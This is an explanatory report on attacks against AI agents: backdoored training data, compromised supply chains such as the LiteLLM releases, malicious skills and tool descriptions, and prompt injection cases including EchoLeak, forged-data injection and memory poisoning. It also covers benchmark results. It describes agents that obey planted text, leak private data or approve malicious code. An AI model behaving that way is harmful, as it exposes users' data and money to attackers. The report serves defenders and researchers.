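Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the poison first, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the finished model. Attackers lose much of that disadvantage if they can test their poison against the filter beforehand. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* therefore suggests restricting who knows how a filter works if tests show that attackers can get past it by trial and error. The November findings also give developers a reason to test the full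 mixture they plan to train on, as well as each batch. Clarke and colleagues propose removing templates and tags that reveal an example's source, since these could act as triggers, but they haven't tested this.

Testers are very unlikely to find an unknown trigger by searching if the attacker chose it well. Bowers and colleagues used a phrase containing a random password of 20 letters and digits, which allows about 7 × 10³⁵ possibilities. Some of the poisoned filters also became easier to fool with other tricks, which may give testers an indirect sign of poisoning. Adding correctly labelled examples of such tricks to the training data often removed this sign. Triggers made of ordinary text are easier to guess, so a company could test its agents with its own name, file paths and document templates.

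Researchers can also look for backdoors inside the model. In April 2024 Anthropic reported that probes, simple detectors trained on a model's internal activity, could predict when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. Disabling backdoors has been harder. In November 2026 Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt*, tried to do this in 16 models by pushing their internal activity in a direction based on that probe, but it worked no better than pushing in random directions. A direction calculated from the trigger worked better, but a defender would already have to know the trigger, and finding it is the hardest part of the problem. Anthropic also reported in January 2026 that its pre-release checks can catch a model trained to sabotage the company overtly, but such a model is easier to catch than one that behaves well until it sees a specific phrase.

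The results above are mixed, so a developer can't assume that retraining on clean data has removed a backdoor. Retraining should work much better once the developer knows the trigger, because they can then train the model to respond normally when it appears.

For agents, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check each action before it runs. A command to download and run a script from an unknown address is suspicious whatever prompted it, so the check doesn't depend on finding the trigger. This check would do less to protect the bank from the fraud ring, because the loan agent is supposed to approve loans.

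## Malicious packages, model files and add-ons

A check on an agent's actions is only as reliable as the software that runs it, and most of that software comes from outside the company. Suppose the bank builds its loan agent from four kinds of components. Code libraries connect the agent to the model and the bank's databases, a small downloaded model reads scanned payslips, an add-on called a skill gives the agent instructions for assessing self-employed applicants, and a tool server run by another firm looks up credit files.

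Each part works with the access that the bank gave the agent, so anyone who tampers with a part can use that access too. A part such as a library may also load 50 other libraries that nobody at the bank chose, and a weakness in any of them is also a weakness in the bank's system. Security engineers call this chain of suppliers the software supply chain.

### From a security scanner to Mercor's files

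When someone has already published the code they need, programmers usually reuse it. They name the library they want, and an installer downloads it from a public registry, along with everything it depends on. Almost anyone can publish on PyPI, the main registry for the Python programming language. Installed code usually runs with the programmer's own permissions.

LiteLLM is a Python library that lets a program use many companies' models through one interface. It often runs on machines that hold keys to all those services, which makes those machines attractive targets for thieves.

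Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the March 2026 attack on LiteLLM to March 19, when attackers compromised Trivy, a tool that scans software for security flaws. LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy automatically. According to Dholakia and Jaff's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), the system didn't specify a version of Trivy, all its steps shared one environment, and that environment held the long-lived passwords for publishing releases. The altered scanner could therefore read the passwords.

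On March 24 the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM straight to PyPI. The public source code stayed clean, so reading it would not have revealed the malware. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a post from Mozilla.ai, warns about such mismatches between source code and published packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malware looked for cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials, encrypted them and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

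LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's other figures support the longer time. LiteLLM gets at most 20 million downloads a week, or about 2,000 a minute, so 40 minutes would normally produce no more than 80,000. PyPI counted over 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions alone. The number of victims is probably much smaller, because automated systems often reinstall the same library many times a day.

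One victim was Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to affected experts, confirms that the malware let an intruder into some of its systems between March 24 and 30 and that the intruder downloaded data. PyPI had removed the packages within hours, but removing them doesn't cancel keys already stolen.

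The amount of data taken is less clear. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have up to four terabytes, including source code and database records. The gang published samples that appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Mercor did not answer Nolan's questions about the claim, and it was unclear how Lapsus$ got the data. Security researchers believe that TeamPCP, the group linked to the LiteLLM attack, had begun working with Lapsus$.

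In June, Mercor (2026) said the breach had affected sensitive information about "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts. It gave no number, but even 1% would be almost 50,000 people. It also described the effect on customers' information as very limited, though information from Mercor reportedly helped the group that got into Claude Mythos Preview. Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that Meta stopped working with Mercor after a security review. This is hard to reconcile with Mercor's claim that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it, unless Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab.

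Mercor confirms that the LiteLLM malware led to the theft of its data, but the four-terabyte figure comes only from the people trying to profit from the theft.

### The second LiteLLM attack

After the March attack, LiteLLM separated the steps of its build system, began signing its release images and stopped using long-lived passwords to publish on PyPI (Dholakia, *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*). On October 21, attackers again published malware under LiteLLM's name. This time, LiteLLM (2026) admits, its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version.

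*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to an experimental platform on which AI agents proposed changes to code. In May an employee accidentally published a file containing the platform's master key. LiteLLM noticed and removed the file but never cancelled the key. On October 10 an attacker used the key to enter the platform and found the agents' access token for GitHub, where LiteLLM keeps its code. The agents only needed to propose changes, but the token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's whole GitHub account and allowed its holder to change anything.

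The attacker then stole two engineers' tokens. A release normally required approval from an account locked to a physical device in the office, but LiteLLM had relaxed the rule that week so that any two engineers could approve a release. The attacker used one stolen identity to request the release and the other to approve it. Jensen and Wang concede that someone with the owner's token could have removed the rule anyway.

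Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud logins to see which AI models they could run. Criminals use such accounts to run models at the owner's expense. When Martin wrote, five days after the attack, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

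### Model files that run code

A model file should contain only numbers, but some formats can also contain commands. Python's pickle format stores steps for rebuilding an object in memory, and one of those steps can be to run a program. A data scientist who opens a downloaded payslip-reading model to test its accuracy may therefore let an attacker steal every access key stored on the laptop. The model may still read payslips perfectly, so the test would raise no suspicion.

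The safetensors format avoids this. Its files hold a short list of names, sizes and positions, followed by the raw numbers, so loading them doesn't run any code. Developers can lose this protection if they let a model's accompanying program files run, which some unusual models require. A safe format also doesn't guarantee that the weights are good, and a poisoned model keeps its backdoor when someone converts it to safetensors.

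### Skills that steal data or take over the agent

A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with small programs, that an agent loads when a task requires it. People share skills on marketplaces such as ClawHub, which serves users of the OpenClaw agent. A malicious skill can attack through its programs, as a malicious software library can, or through the instructions it gives the model.

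Attackers can also use the written instructions to disguise theft. *MalSkillBench* (2026), a collection of malicious skills for testing detectors, describes how attackers make theft sound like a normal part of a task by presenting reading someone's passwords as "authentication setup" and gathering files as "context synchronization". One skill in the collection changed the agent so that every later session downloaded and ran the attacker's code, even if the user never used the skill again.

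Four audits give some idea of how common malicious skills are. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), from February, confirmed that 157 skills were malicious. For *MalSkills* (2026), from March, two researchers examined 620 skills that its scanner had flagged and confirmed that 400 were malicious. *Technical Report* (2026), from May, confirmed 76 in an old copy of ClawHub, but its researchers didn't have time to review everything they had flagged. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026), from June, found 82 that hid an attack behind useful-looking functions, after people reviewed a sample of the flagged skills.

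| Audit | Skills scanned | Confirmed malicious | Share of all scanned |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| March | About 150,000, from 7 registries | 400 | 0.27% |
| May | One old copy of ClawHub | 76 | Unknown |
| June | 134,934, from 3 marketplaces | 82 (hidden attacks only) | At least 0.06% |

These shares are minimums, since people only checked skills that a scanner had flagged. If 0.27% of skills are malicious, a company whose staff install 50 at random has about a one in eight chance of installing at least one malicious skill. Real users don't choose at random, though, so the risk depends on whether attackers promote their skills successfully.

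*SKILLLITE* (2026) gives a much higher figure, citing the network company Cisco for more than 800 malicious skills on ClawHub, roughly 20% of the marketplace. That implies a total of only about 4,000 skills. The same 800 would be 0.6% of the 134,934 skills in the June audit. A few attackers can flood a small marketplace, and the February audit attributed 54.1% of the malicious activity it observed to a single actor.

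Marketplaces' own checks have missed many of these skills. *MalSkills* found 262 of its 400 malicious skills in three registries that advertise security measures. But its scanner was wrong about 220 of the 620 skills it flagged, so automatically deleting every flagged skill would remove about one harmless skill for every two malicious ones. Human review helps, and the marketplaces removed all 157 skills from the February audit once researchers reported them.

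### Tool servers

A tool server lets an agent take actions, such as looking up a credit file. Many tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. When the agent connects, the server sends a description of each tool in ordinary language. This description goes into the model's context and guides when the model uses the tool and what information it sends.

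This lets the server's owner influence the model before any applicant sends a document. The owner could falsely state in a currency converter's description that the tool needs the applicant's full bank statement, and the model might send it. The owner could also add an instruction to copy outgoing emails to another address, which the model might follow even if the email tool belongs to an honest supplier. This is a form of prompt injection, and staff can easily miss it because they may see only the tool's name when they approve it. If the server runs on its owner's machines, the owner can also change the tool or its description after the bank has approved the tool.

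A server built in good faith can still contain a malicious library. In March, LiteLLM warned that tool servers and agent frameworks could have installed malicious versions of its library for people who had never chosen to use it.

### Coding assistants and packages that don't exist

Coding assistants make these problems worse because many can install packages themselves. A programmer might look up an unfamiliar library before installing it, but an assistant can add ten in a few minutes while its user does something else. The assistant often runs on a machine that holds passwords and the keys used to publish packages. PyPI describes how malware uses stolen publishing keys to infect other packages, which then steal more keys.

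An assistant can also try to install a package that has never existed, because its model predicts the name and can get it wrong. The model might combine the names of a bank-statement format and a popular file reader into a plausible package name. Usually the installation fails and the assistant tries something else.

An attacker can ask popular models for many small programs, note which nonexistent packages they repeatedly name, and register one of those names on PyPI with malware inside. The next time an assistant invents that name, the installation succeeds. The package may also do the promised job, so nobody investigates. Older attacks of this kind relied on people mistyping a package name. With invented names, the attacker can learn in advance which mistakes a model tends to make, and thousands of customers may use the same model.

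Checking that a package exists gives no protection once the attacker has registered it. People are unlikely to notice one new package, because PyPI gains about 700 to 800 projects a day. A company can limit its assistants to an approved list of packages and have a person review additions. This slows programmers down when they need a new package, but it works whether the package name was invented, mistyped or suggested by a malicious web page.

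### Which defences work on which parts

A digital signature lets a customer check that a file came from a particular publisher and that nobody has changed it since. It would expose a model file swapped on a download site. But the October attack shows its main weakness, because customers who checked the signature would have confirmed only that the malware came from LiteLLM's own system.

Pinning means naming the exact version to use instead of accepting the newest. A lock file also records a fingerprint of each package, so the installer rejects a changed file even if it has the same version number. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installs during the March attack took the newest version. LiteLLM's official ready-made software image was unaffected by that attack because its components were pinned. In October the attackers published malicious images as well, but customers who stayed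 on an earlier version were safe. A lock file does not protect against a package that was already malicious when first pinned, as an invented package would be.

Customers still have to update sometimes. PyPI recommends a cooldown, a setting that refuses any package published in the last few days. A three-day cooldown would have blocked both LiteLLM attacks. Urgent security fixes need an exception. If everyone waited, there would also be fewer victims to report an attack. PyPI received 13 reports from users in March, but it also works with researchers who scan new packages, so it does not rely only on victims' reports.

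A component inventory, often called a software bill of materials, lists every part of a product and its version. A company can use it to check within minutes whether it uses a package that has just turned out to be malicious, although the inventory doesn't prevent attacks. It should include model files, skills and tool servers as well as libraries. It also has to cover the temporary machines that build and test software, since one of these may install a malicious package, have its keys stolen and be deleted an hour later.

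Isolated execution means running a software component where it can reach only the files, keys and web addresses it needs. If LiteLLM had run Trivy away from its publishing passwords in March, the altered scanner could not have stolen them. Blocking connections to unknown addresses would have stopped the LiteLLM malware from sending stolen keys to its usual destination. Isolation takes work to set up, and programmers tend to loosen it when a tool stops working.

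| Defence | Code libraries | Model files | Skills | Tool servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing | Stops swapped files, but not a hijacked publisher | Same | Same | Can't show that a description is honest |
| Pinning with fingerprints | Stops later changes | Stops later changes | Stops later changes, unless the skill downloads more | Works for a local copy, but not for code on the owner's machines |
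| Inventory | Finds affected products | Finds affected products | Finds affected agents | Finds affected agents |
| Safer file format | No effect | Stops hidden commands, but not backdoors | No effect | No effect |
| Isolated execution | Limits what malware can steal | Limits hidden commands | Limits programs, but not misleading advice | Limits local programs, but not what the model chooses to send |

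Isolation works least well when a component does harm through its normal job. A payslip reader with no internet connection and no passwords can still report a salary of £90,000 when the page shows £30,000, and the loan agent will use that figure unless the bank checks it against another source.

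## Instructions and false data hidden in what an AI agent reads

An agent can carry out an attacker's instructions even when none of its components is compromised, because outsiders write much of what it reads. With prompt injection, the attacker doesn't need access to the agent's software or the user's computer, and may only need to send an email.

### How one email leads to a leak

Suppose a loan officer asks an AI agent to summarise the day's email. The agent writes a tool call to fetch the messages, and 20 of them go into the model's context after the officer's request. One looks like a newsletter from a property surveyor, but a paragraph near the bottom instructs the agent to include this week's applicants and their incomes in the summary and to send a copy to an outside address for the records.

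The model can't reliably tell this paragraph from the officer's request. If it treats the paragraph as part of its task, it writes a tool call to search the officer's files, which adds the applicants' details to its context. It then writes another tool call to email them to the outside address. The email program sends the message because the agent is using the officer's account. The agent then writes a good summary, so the officer has no reason to suspect anything.

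The officer might miss the paragraph even after opening the newsletter. *Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) describes a test in which Saxton put six instructions for AI assistants in a fake council web page about bin collections. He hid five from human readers, for example in white text on a white background, and put the sixth in a visible note. The software that extracted the page's text dropped the one in a code comment and the one in an image description, but the other four reached the model as ordinary text.

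The theft from the loan officer required an agent that could access private data, read text from an untrusted source and send data out. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. Removing any one of the three abilities stops the leak but also makes the agent less useful.

| What the bank removes | Why the leak fails | What the officer loses |
|---|---|---|
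| Private data | The agent reads the newsletter alone, with no access to other messages or files | Summaries that draw on the whole inbox |
| Untrusted content | The agent reads only text written inside the bank, so it never sees the newsletter | Summaries of mail from outside |
| A way to send data out | The agent finds the incomes but can show them only to the officer | Automatic replies and forwarding |

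Private data can leave an agent's system by routes that are easy to overlook. If an agent's answer includes a picture, the app displaying it may fetch the picture from whatever web address the model wrote. An attacker can get the model to put private data into that address, so that the request for the picture sends the data to the attacker's server. Data can also leave through a legitimate tool. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) describes a demonstration from April 2025 in which a malicious tool, advertised as a source of random facts, got an agent to send a user's WhatsApp history to a stranger through the genuine WhatsApp tool.

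Blocking leaks doesn't prevent other kinds of harm. One of Saxton's instructions was for the model to say that a £52 subscription was free, an attack that needs no private data or outgoing message. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* reports that Israeli researchers hijacked Google's Gemini assistant with prompts hidden in calendar invitations, and that attackers could use this method to control internet-connected devices.

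### EchoLeak and the web-form leaks

In June 2025 the company Aim Security published EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their company's emails and documents. The attacker sent an employee an ordinary-looking email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, it retrieved the email along with internal files. The instructions then made Copilot write the most sensitive information available to it into the address of an image, without the employee having to click on anything.

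Microsoft had defences against this, but the researchers bypassed each one. They worded the instructions as if for a human reader, so the prompt-injection filter missed them. They wrote the link in a less common format that Copilot didn't remove. Copilot loaded images only from approved sites, so they routed the request through a Microsoft service on the approved list. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it had not affected any customers.

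A ban on loading outside images would have closed this route whatever the email contained. The Decoder reports that such hard limits can reliably stop some attacks but also remove useful features. Zenity, a company that tests the security of AI agents, says vendors often relax these limits under competitive pressure.

In April 2026 Capsule Security reported leaks through agents built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce. An outsider typed instructions into a public web form, and the agent that processed the entries looked up customer records and emailed them out. Web forms are hard to protect because they are meant to accept text from strangers. Both companies had received earlier warnings. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Vulnerable to ‘Silent Hijacking,’ Security Researchers Warn* describes demonstrations in which Zenity got Copilot Studio agents to leak entire customer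 databases and got Salesforce's Einstein to redirect customer messages to an attacker's address.

### Forged data instead of orders

Leading models now ignore most simple hidden instructions, at least in tests with fixed wording. An attacker can instead forge the facts that the agent relies on. Choi, Kim and colleagues call this agent data injection in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026).

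When an agent fetches an email, it receives a record with separate fields for the sender, the subject and the body. The email service fills in the sender field, so the agent has some reason to trust that field, but anyone can write anything in the body. Punctuation such as quotation marks and brackets marks where each field ends. An attacker can write a body that imitates the end of one record and the start of another that appears to come from the officer's manager. A conventional program would still process this as one email because it follows exact rules, but a language model interprets the structure by how it looks and may treat it as two.

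Choi and colleagues express the difference from ordinary injection as a formula, which can also be set out as a table. *I* stands for the agent's instructions, *T* for data from a trusted source, *U* for untrusted data and *A* for the attacker's text.

| | Instructions | Trusted data | Untrusted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent receives | *I* | *T* | *U* + *A* |
| How it behaves if hidden orders work | *I* + *A* | *T* | *U* |
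| How it behaves if forged data works | *I* | *T* + *A* | *U* |

An agent that reads forged data keeps doing the job its user gave it, so nothing about its goal looks wrong. For example, a loan applicant could end a letter to the bank with text formatted like a reply from the credit bureau. The bank's loan agent would then apply the bank's real rules to the forged score.

The researchers asked six models simple questions, such as who wrote the first comment on a page, and counted how often the models gave the attacker's answer. Some of the data the models read was in JSON, a common format for passing records between programs, and came from emails, calendars, shared files and similar sources. The rest was descriptions of web pages like those that browser agents read.

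| Model | Success with JSON records | Success with web page data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8% | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 40.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3% | 93.3% |

The web figures are all multiples of one-fifteenth, so each probably comes from about 15 attacks, too few to rank the models precisely. All six models date from the second half of 2025, and their makers have since released better ones.

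Forged records could work even with inaccurate punctuation. On GPT-5.2, those with dollar signs in place of quotation marks succeeded 38.8% of the time. Programmers normally protect software by marking an outsider's punctuation as plain text, but the models often misread marked punctuation too. Having a complete fake record mattered more, as loose fake fields that didn't form a proper record succeeded only 11.8% to 20.0% of the time across the six models.

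Choi and colleagues then tested GPT-5.2 as a tool-using agent in simulated offices, banks and travel services. Without added defences, it fell for 49.1% of 108 forged-data attacks but only 0.2% of 935 attacks that used hidden orders. A bank that tested its agent only with hidden orders would badly underestimate the risk from forged data.

The same method worked on commercial products. Browser agents number the buttons on a page and use those numbers to click them. The researchers wrote a product review containing a fake "Read More" button with the number of the real "Buy Now" button. This could make Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser click "Buy Now" while trying to read more reviews. The attack failed on ChatGPT Atlas, which used random identifiers that the reviewer couldn't predict.

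Two other attacks worked on the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. In one, a stranger's comment on a public software project appeared to come from the project's maintainer, and the agent ran the command recommended in the comment. In the other, the description of a proposed code change contained a forged record of the agent fetching the code and finding it harmless. The agent treated this record as its own earlier check and accepted the actual change, which was malicious.

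The coding agents asked the user's permission first, but they justified the request with the forged information. Claude in Chrome asked before clicking but didn't say which button. An approval step helps little if the person approving sees only the agent's mistaken account. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the researchers' reports. The attacker needs to know how the agent lays out its data, but can often learn this by running the agent on their own computer.

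### Planted documents

Many agents look things up in a collection of documents, such as a bank's lending policies. The search software turns each passage into a list of numbers, chosen so that passages about similar subjects get similar lists. It does the same with the question, then gives the model the few passages whose lists are closest to the question's.

To plant a false answer to a particular question, an attacker needs a passage that ranks near the top of the search results for that question and leads the model to give the false answer. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Zou, Geng and colleagues built such passages by joining text that resembled the question to text that supported the false answer. Five passages per question produced the attacker's answer about 90% of the time, even in a collection of millions of passages.

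A large collection gives little protection because the planted passages only have to outrank the few best genuine ones. If the software returns five passages and the attacker wrote all five, the model never receives the bank's real policy. The attacker still has to guess roughly what people will ask and get the passages into the collection. Getting them in is difficult with a locked policy library, easy with a shared folder that suppliers can edit, and easiest with a mailbox, as in EchoLeak, since anyone can add a document by sending an email.

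### Altered memories and spread between agents

Some agents save notes from one session and reload them in later ones, for example to remember that a user prefers short answers. An attacker who gets a false note saved can influence the agent long after the email that delivered it is gone. eSecurity Planet reports that Zenity used an email to plant "malicious memories" in ChatGPT that could affect future sessions. SmarterArticles reports that the security company Check Point found attackers using configuration files, which agents load and trust in every session, in a similar way.

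A hijacked agent can also spread the attack to other agents. In 2024, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi built an email that made an AI assistant copy the attack into its own replies, which could make the recipients' assistants do the same. They tested it only in a closed environment. Whether such an attack spreads depends on how many assistants each copy reaches and what share of them copy it again. If each hijacked assistant writes to 20 others and 10% of them copy the attack, the number of new victims doubles every round, so a single hijacked assistant leads to more than 1,000 new victims in the tenth round alone. If only 2% copy it, each hijacked assistant produces 0.4 new victims on average, and the attack soon dies out. Moderately better resistance can therefore stop an outbreak, even though some attacks still succeed.

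Attacks can spread faster when agents share permissions. KIberblick's *AgentCorruption* (2026), a German account of a Zenity report published on October 8, explains how an attacker chatting with one agent could gain control of every agent in the same customer account and region on AgentCore, Amazon's platform for running AI agents. The attack started with the attacker's own chat message, so it was closer to a jailbreak than to text planted by a third party, but planted text could have contained the same request.

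Each AgentCore agent runs in its own small virtual machine, which isolates it from the others. A service inside that machine gives the agent temporary login credentials for Amazon's cloud. The researchers built a simple agent with a standard web tool and asked it to fetch the credentials and send them to their server. It did, and the credentials also worked from the researchers' own computer.

By default, the credentials gave access to far more than one agent. The researchers could list the other agents, download their source code, read users' private conversations and collect keys to connected services. They also wrote instructions into other agents' long-term memory to visit a web address before every answer and follow the directions there. The stolen credentials expired within hours, but the altered memories remained, and users would have gone on talking to what looked like their company's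 normal agent.

Zenity reported the access to credentials on December 25, 2025, and the excessive permissions on January 12, 2026. Amazon made the first step harder in February, but the permissions were still unchanged on June 22. By September 29, Amazon had cut them back sharply, so that an agent's credentials no longer let it call other agents or read their private conversations. Amazon does not regard the original behaviour as a vulnerability and called it "expected and documented". Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, also describes a full attack chain that starts from the default permissions of AgentCore's starter toolkit. The two findings suggest that the defaults were dangerous, even if the documentation described them accurately. A customer who had given each agent its own narrow permissions would have limited the damage to the agent that the attacker was chatting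 with.

### Alibaba Cloud's prompts to its customers' agents

Software vendors, as well as attackers, can send instructions to other people's agents. In December 2026 a developer using Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool found that some ordinary queries returned a block of English text written for his AI agent. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the text contained instructions to report the computer's login name, the user's email address for code changes, the address of the project's code, and the agent's own task, instructions and tools, none of which was needed to answer his queries.

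The developer checked that the text came from Alibaba's servers. The text also appeared when he used a different program, but only if the request carried the official tool's exact identifying string. He ran these checks on his own machine, and another forum user couldn't reproduce the behaviour. Alibaba then confirmed that it had sent such prompts, which largely settled the question.

The company said that frequent calls by an AI agent had triggered a measure against suspected automated abuse, and that it would use the details only for security. It promised to stop returning countermeasures as prompts. Its explanation doesn't fully fit, because the developer got the text from a single request, though an hour of earlier use may have got him flagged. The Hacker News found no sign that any agent had handed over the data, and Alibaba hasn't said whether it received any.

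A security check can confirm that a reply comes from a genuine supplier, but not that the agent should follow the instructions in it. A bank that sorts its sources into trusted companies and untrusted strangers would have wrongly trusted Alibaba's official service.

### How common such attacks are

Researchers carried out EchoLeak, the form attacks, the data forgeries and the AgentCorruption chain to show they were possible. Such demonstrations are frequent. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) counted four teams that broke AI agents in different ways within ten days in July 2026. There is less evidence of criminal use, and it mostly shows attempts.

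Google's security team searched the Common Crawl web archive for hidden instructions and published the results in April 2026. Much of what it found was harmless, such as pranks and requests that AI agents stay away. Some site owners tried to get AI systems to recommend their businesses. A smaller group of pages contained instructions to steal data or destroy files, mostly in crude ways. Google saw little use of the advanced techniques researchers had published in 2025, but the number of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The archive contains no private email or shared documents, so the scan did not cover attacks like EchoLeak.

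Other companies have found attempts to make money. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. The presence of this text does not show that any agent made a payment. A Taiwanese news report, *駭客瞄準AI代理部署隱藏指令 自主AI信任危機浮現* (林, 2026), says that Unit 42 recorded real attacks in December 2025 and Zscaler did so in July 2026, and that the targets of such techniques include AI systems that review advertisements.

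Some fraud may not need hidden text. 林 also describes a 2025 test by the security company Guardio in which an agent visited a suspicious-looking fake Walmart site, accepted the wrong product page and tried to complete the purchase.

The highest published rate of prompt injection by third parties comes from Check Point. SmarterArticles reports that Check Point's detections rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of all the prompts it observed, which implies roughly 0.2% in March. Part of the increase could reflect better detectors or more customers using agents, and some detections may be false alarms or harmless pranks.

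Even a low success rate adds up at that frequency. Suppose 1% of an agent's prompts contain hidden orders and the agent follows 0.2% of those orders, the rate for GPT-5.2 in the simulated workplaces. An agent that handles 500 prompts a day would then obey an attacker about once every 100 days, and a bank running 100 such agents would see about one hijacking a day. The crude text that Google found would probably succeed less often, but forged data could succeed far more often.

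## How well current models resist hidden instructions

The estimate of one hijacking a day is based on a success rate of 0.2%, and other tests would lead to very different estimates. For models released in 2026, published success rates for hidden instructions range from under 1% to 99%. Some models are much more vulnerable than others, but much of the range comes from differences in how testers count successes and how hard they let the attacker try.

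### What the percentages count

The attack success rate is the share of test scenarios in which an attack achieves its goal, and the attack resistance rate is 100% minus that figure. Many researchers instead use "attack success rate" to mean the share of individual attempts that succeed, which can make a model look far safer. In a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. But participants could keep trying, and they eventually hijacked the model in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%.

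A more useful figure states how many tries the attacker had. Resistance after *k* attempts is the share of scenarios in which none of the first *k* attempts works. If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success, whatever happened in the others, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and about a 63% chance in 1,000.

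Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from failure. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) found that, with the same number of tries, a model did better when it could read each failure and revise than when it started afresh each time. The difference grew with the number of tries. Attackers can also reuse successful attacks. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed attacks that had worked against Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again on the same model.

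The formula can also overstate the danger, because attacks work more often in some scenarios than in others. Suppose an attack works on 10% of tries in one scenario out of 100 and never works in the other 99. The average success rate is still 0.1% per try, but after 1,000 tries the attacker will have succeeded in only 1% of the scenarios.

A bank might limit the number of attempts, *k*, by blocking applicants who send several suspicious files. This helps against amateurs, but a more careful attacker can test different versions of a file on the same model through their own account and send the bank only the one that worked.

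Testers also disagree about what counts as a successful attack. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4, on long command-line tasks. The average success rate was 19.6% when a language model judged the results and 15.4% when fixed rules checked for evidence such as a changed file. Rates for individual models ranged from 3.2% to 41.9% when judged by the language model.

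Most tests cover only some kinds of attack. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, sorted the attacks in nine benchmarks by nine features, such as whether the text is hidden from the user or takes effect only when a condition is met. They found that 13% of the possible pairings of these features appeared in none of the benchmarks. They then altered 40 cases from one benchmark to fill such gaps, and found successful attacks that the original cases had missed. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, found that participants in a competition to attack an email assistant favoured methods that common benchmarks neglect.

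### From fixed tests to attackers who adapt

AgentDojo, published in 2024, became the most popular benchmark for prompt injection. It gives an agent simulated tools for jobs such as email and banking, and plants ready-made attack text in the tools' output. By 2025 these fixed attacks rarely worked on leading models, and developers of defences reported attack success rates close to zero.

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tried to break twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, *The Attacker Moves Second*, 2025). They used adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defence. In one version, a program tests many wordings on the defended system, keeps those that come closest to working and uses a language model to generate variations on them.

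Most of the twelve defences failed more than 90% of the time. Two of them rely on careful prompting, with one marking which text to trust and the other repeating the user's request after the outside text. These two had let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the adaptive attack beat both more than 95% of the time. Many of the successful attacks contained no obvious command to disobey the user. One presented the attacker's action as a security check the agent had to complete before doing what the user wanted.

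These results make it hard to trust any defence that has been tested only against fixed attacks. Nguyen and colleagues cut the success rate of attacks on a difficult part of their benchmark from 58.2% to 14.3% by adding warnings to the prompt. Their attacks came from a fixed collection, so an attacker who knew about the warnings might do much better.

People were still better attackers than programs in 2025. In a selection of scenarios from Nasr and colleagues' study, the human participants collectively found a working attack for every scenario, while automated search found one for 69%.

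Dziemian and colleagues describe a competition with $40,000 in prizes, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave the user a final reply that didn't reveal it. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

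An attack that beat a resistant model usually worked on less resistant ones too. Attacks that beat Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model in the competition, whereas none of the attacks that beat Alibaba's Qwen3 worked on Opus. One template, telling the model it was in a simulation, worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models with small changes. An attacker who doesn't know which model a bank uses can therefore start by developing attacks against the most resistant one available.

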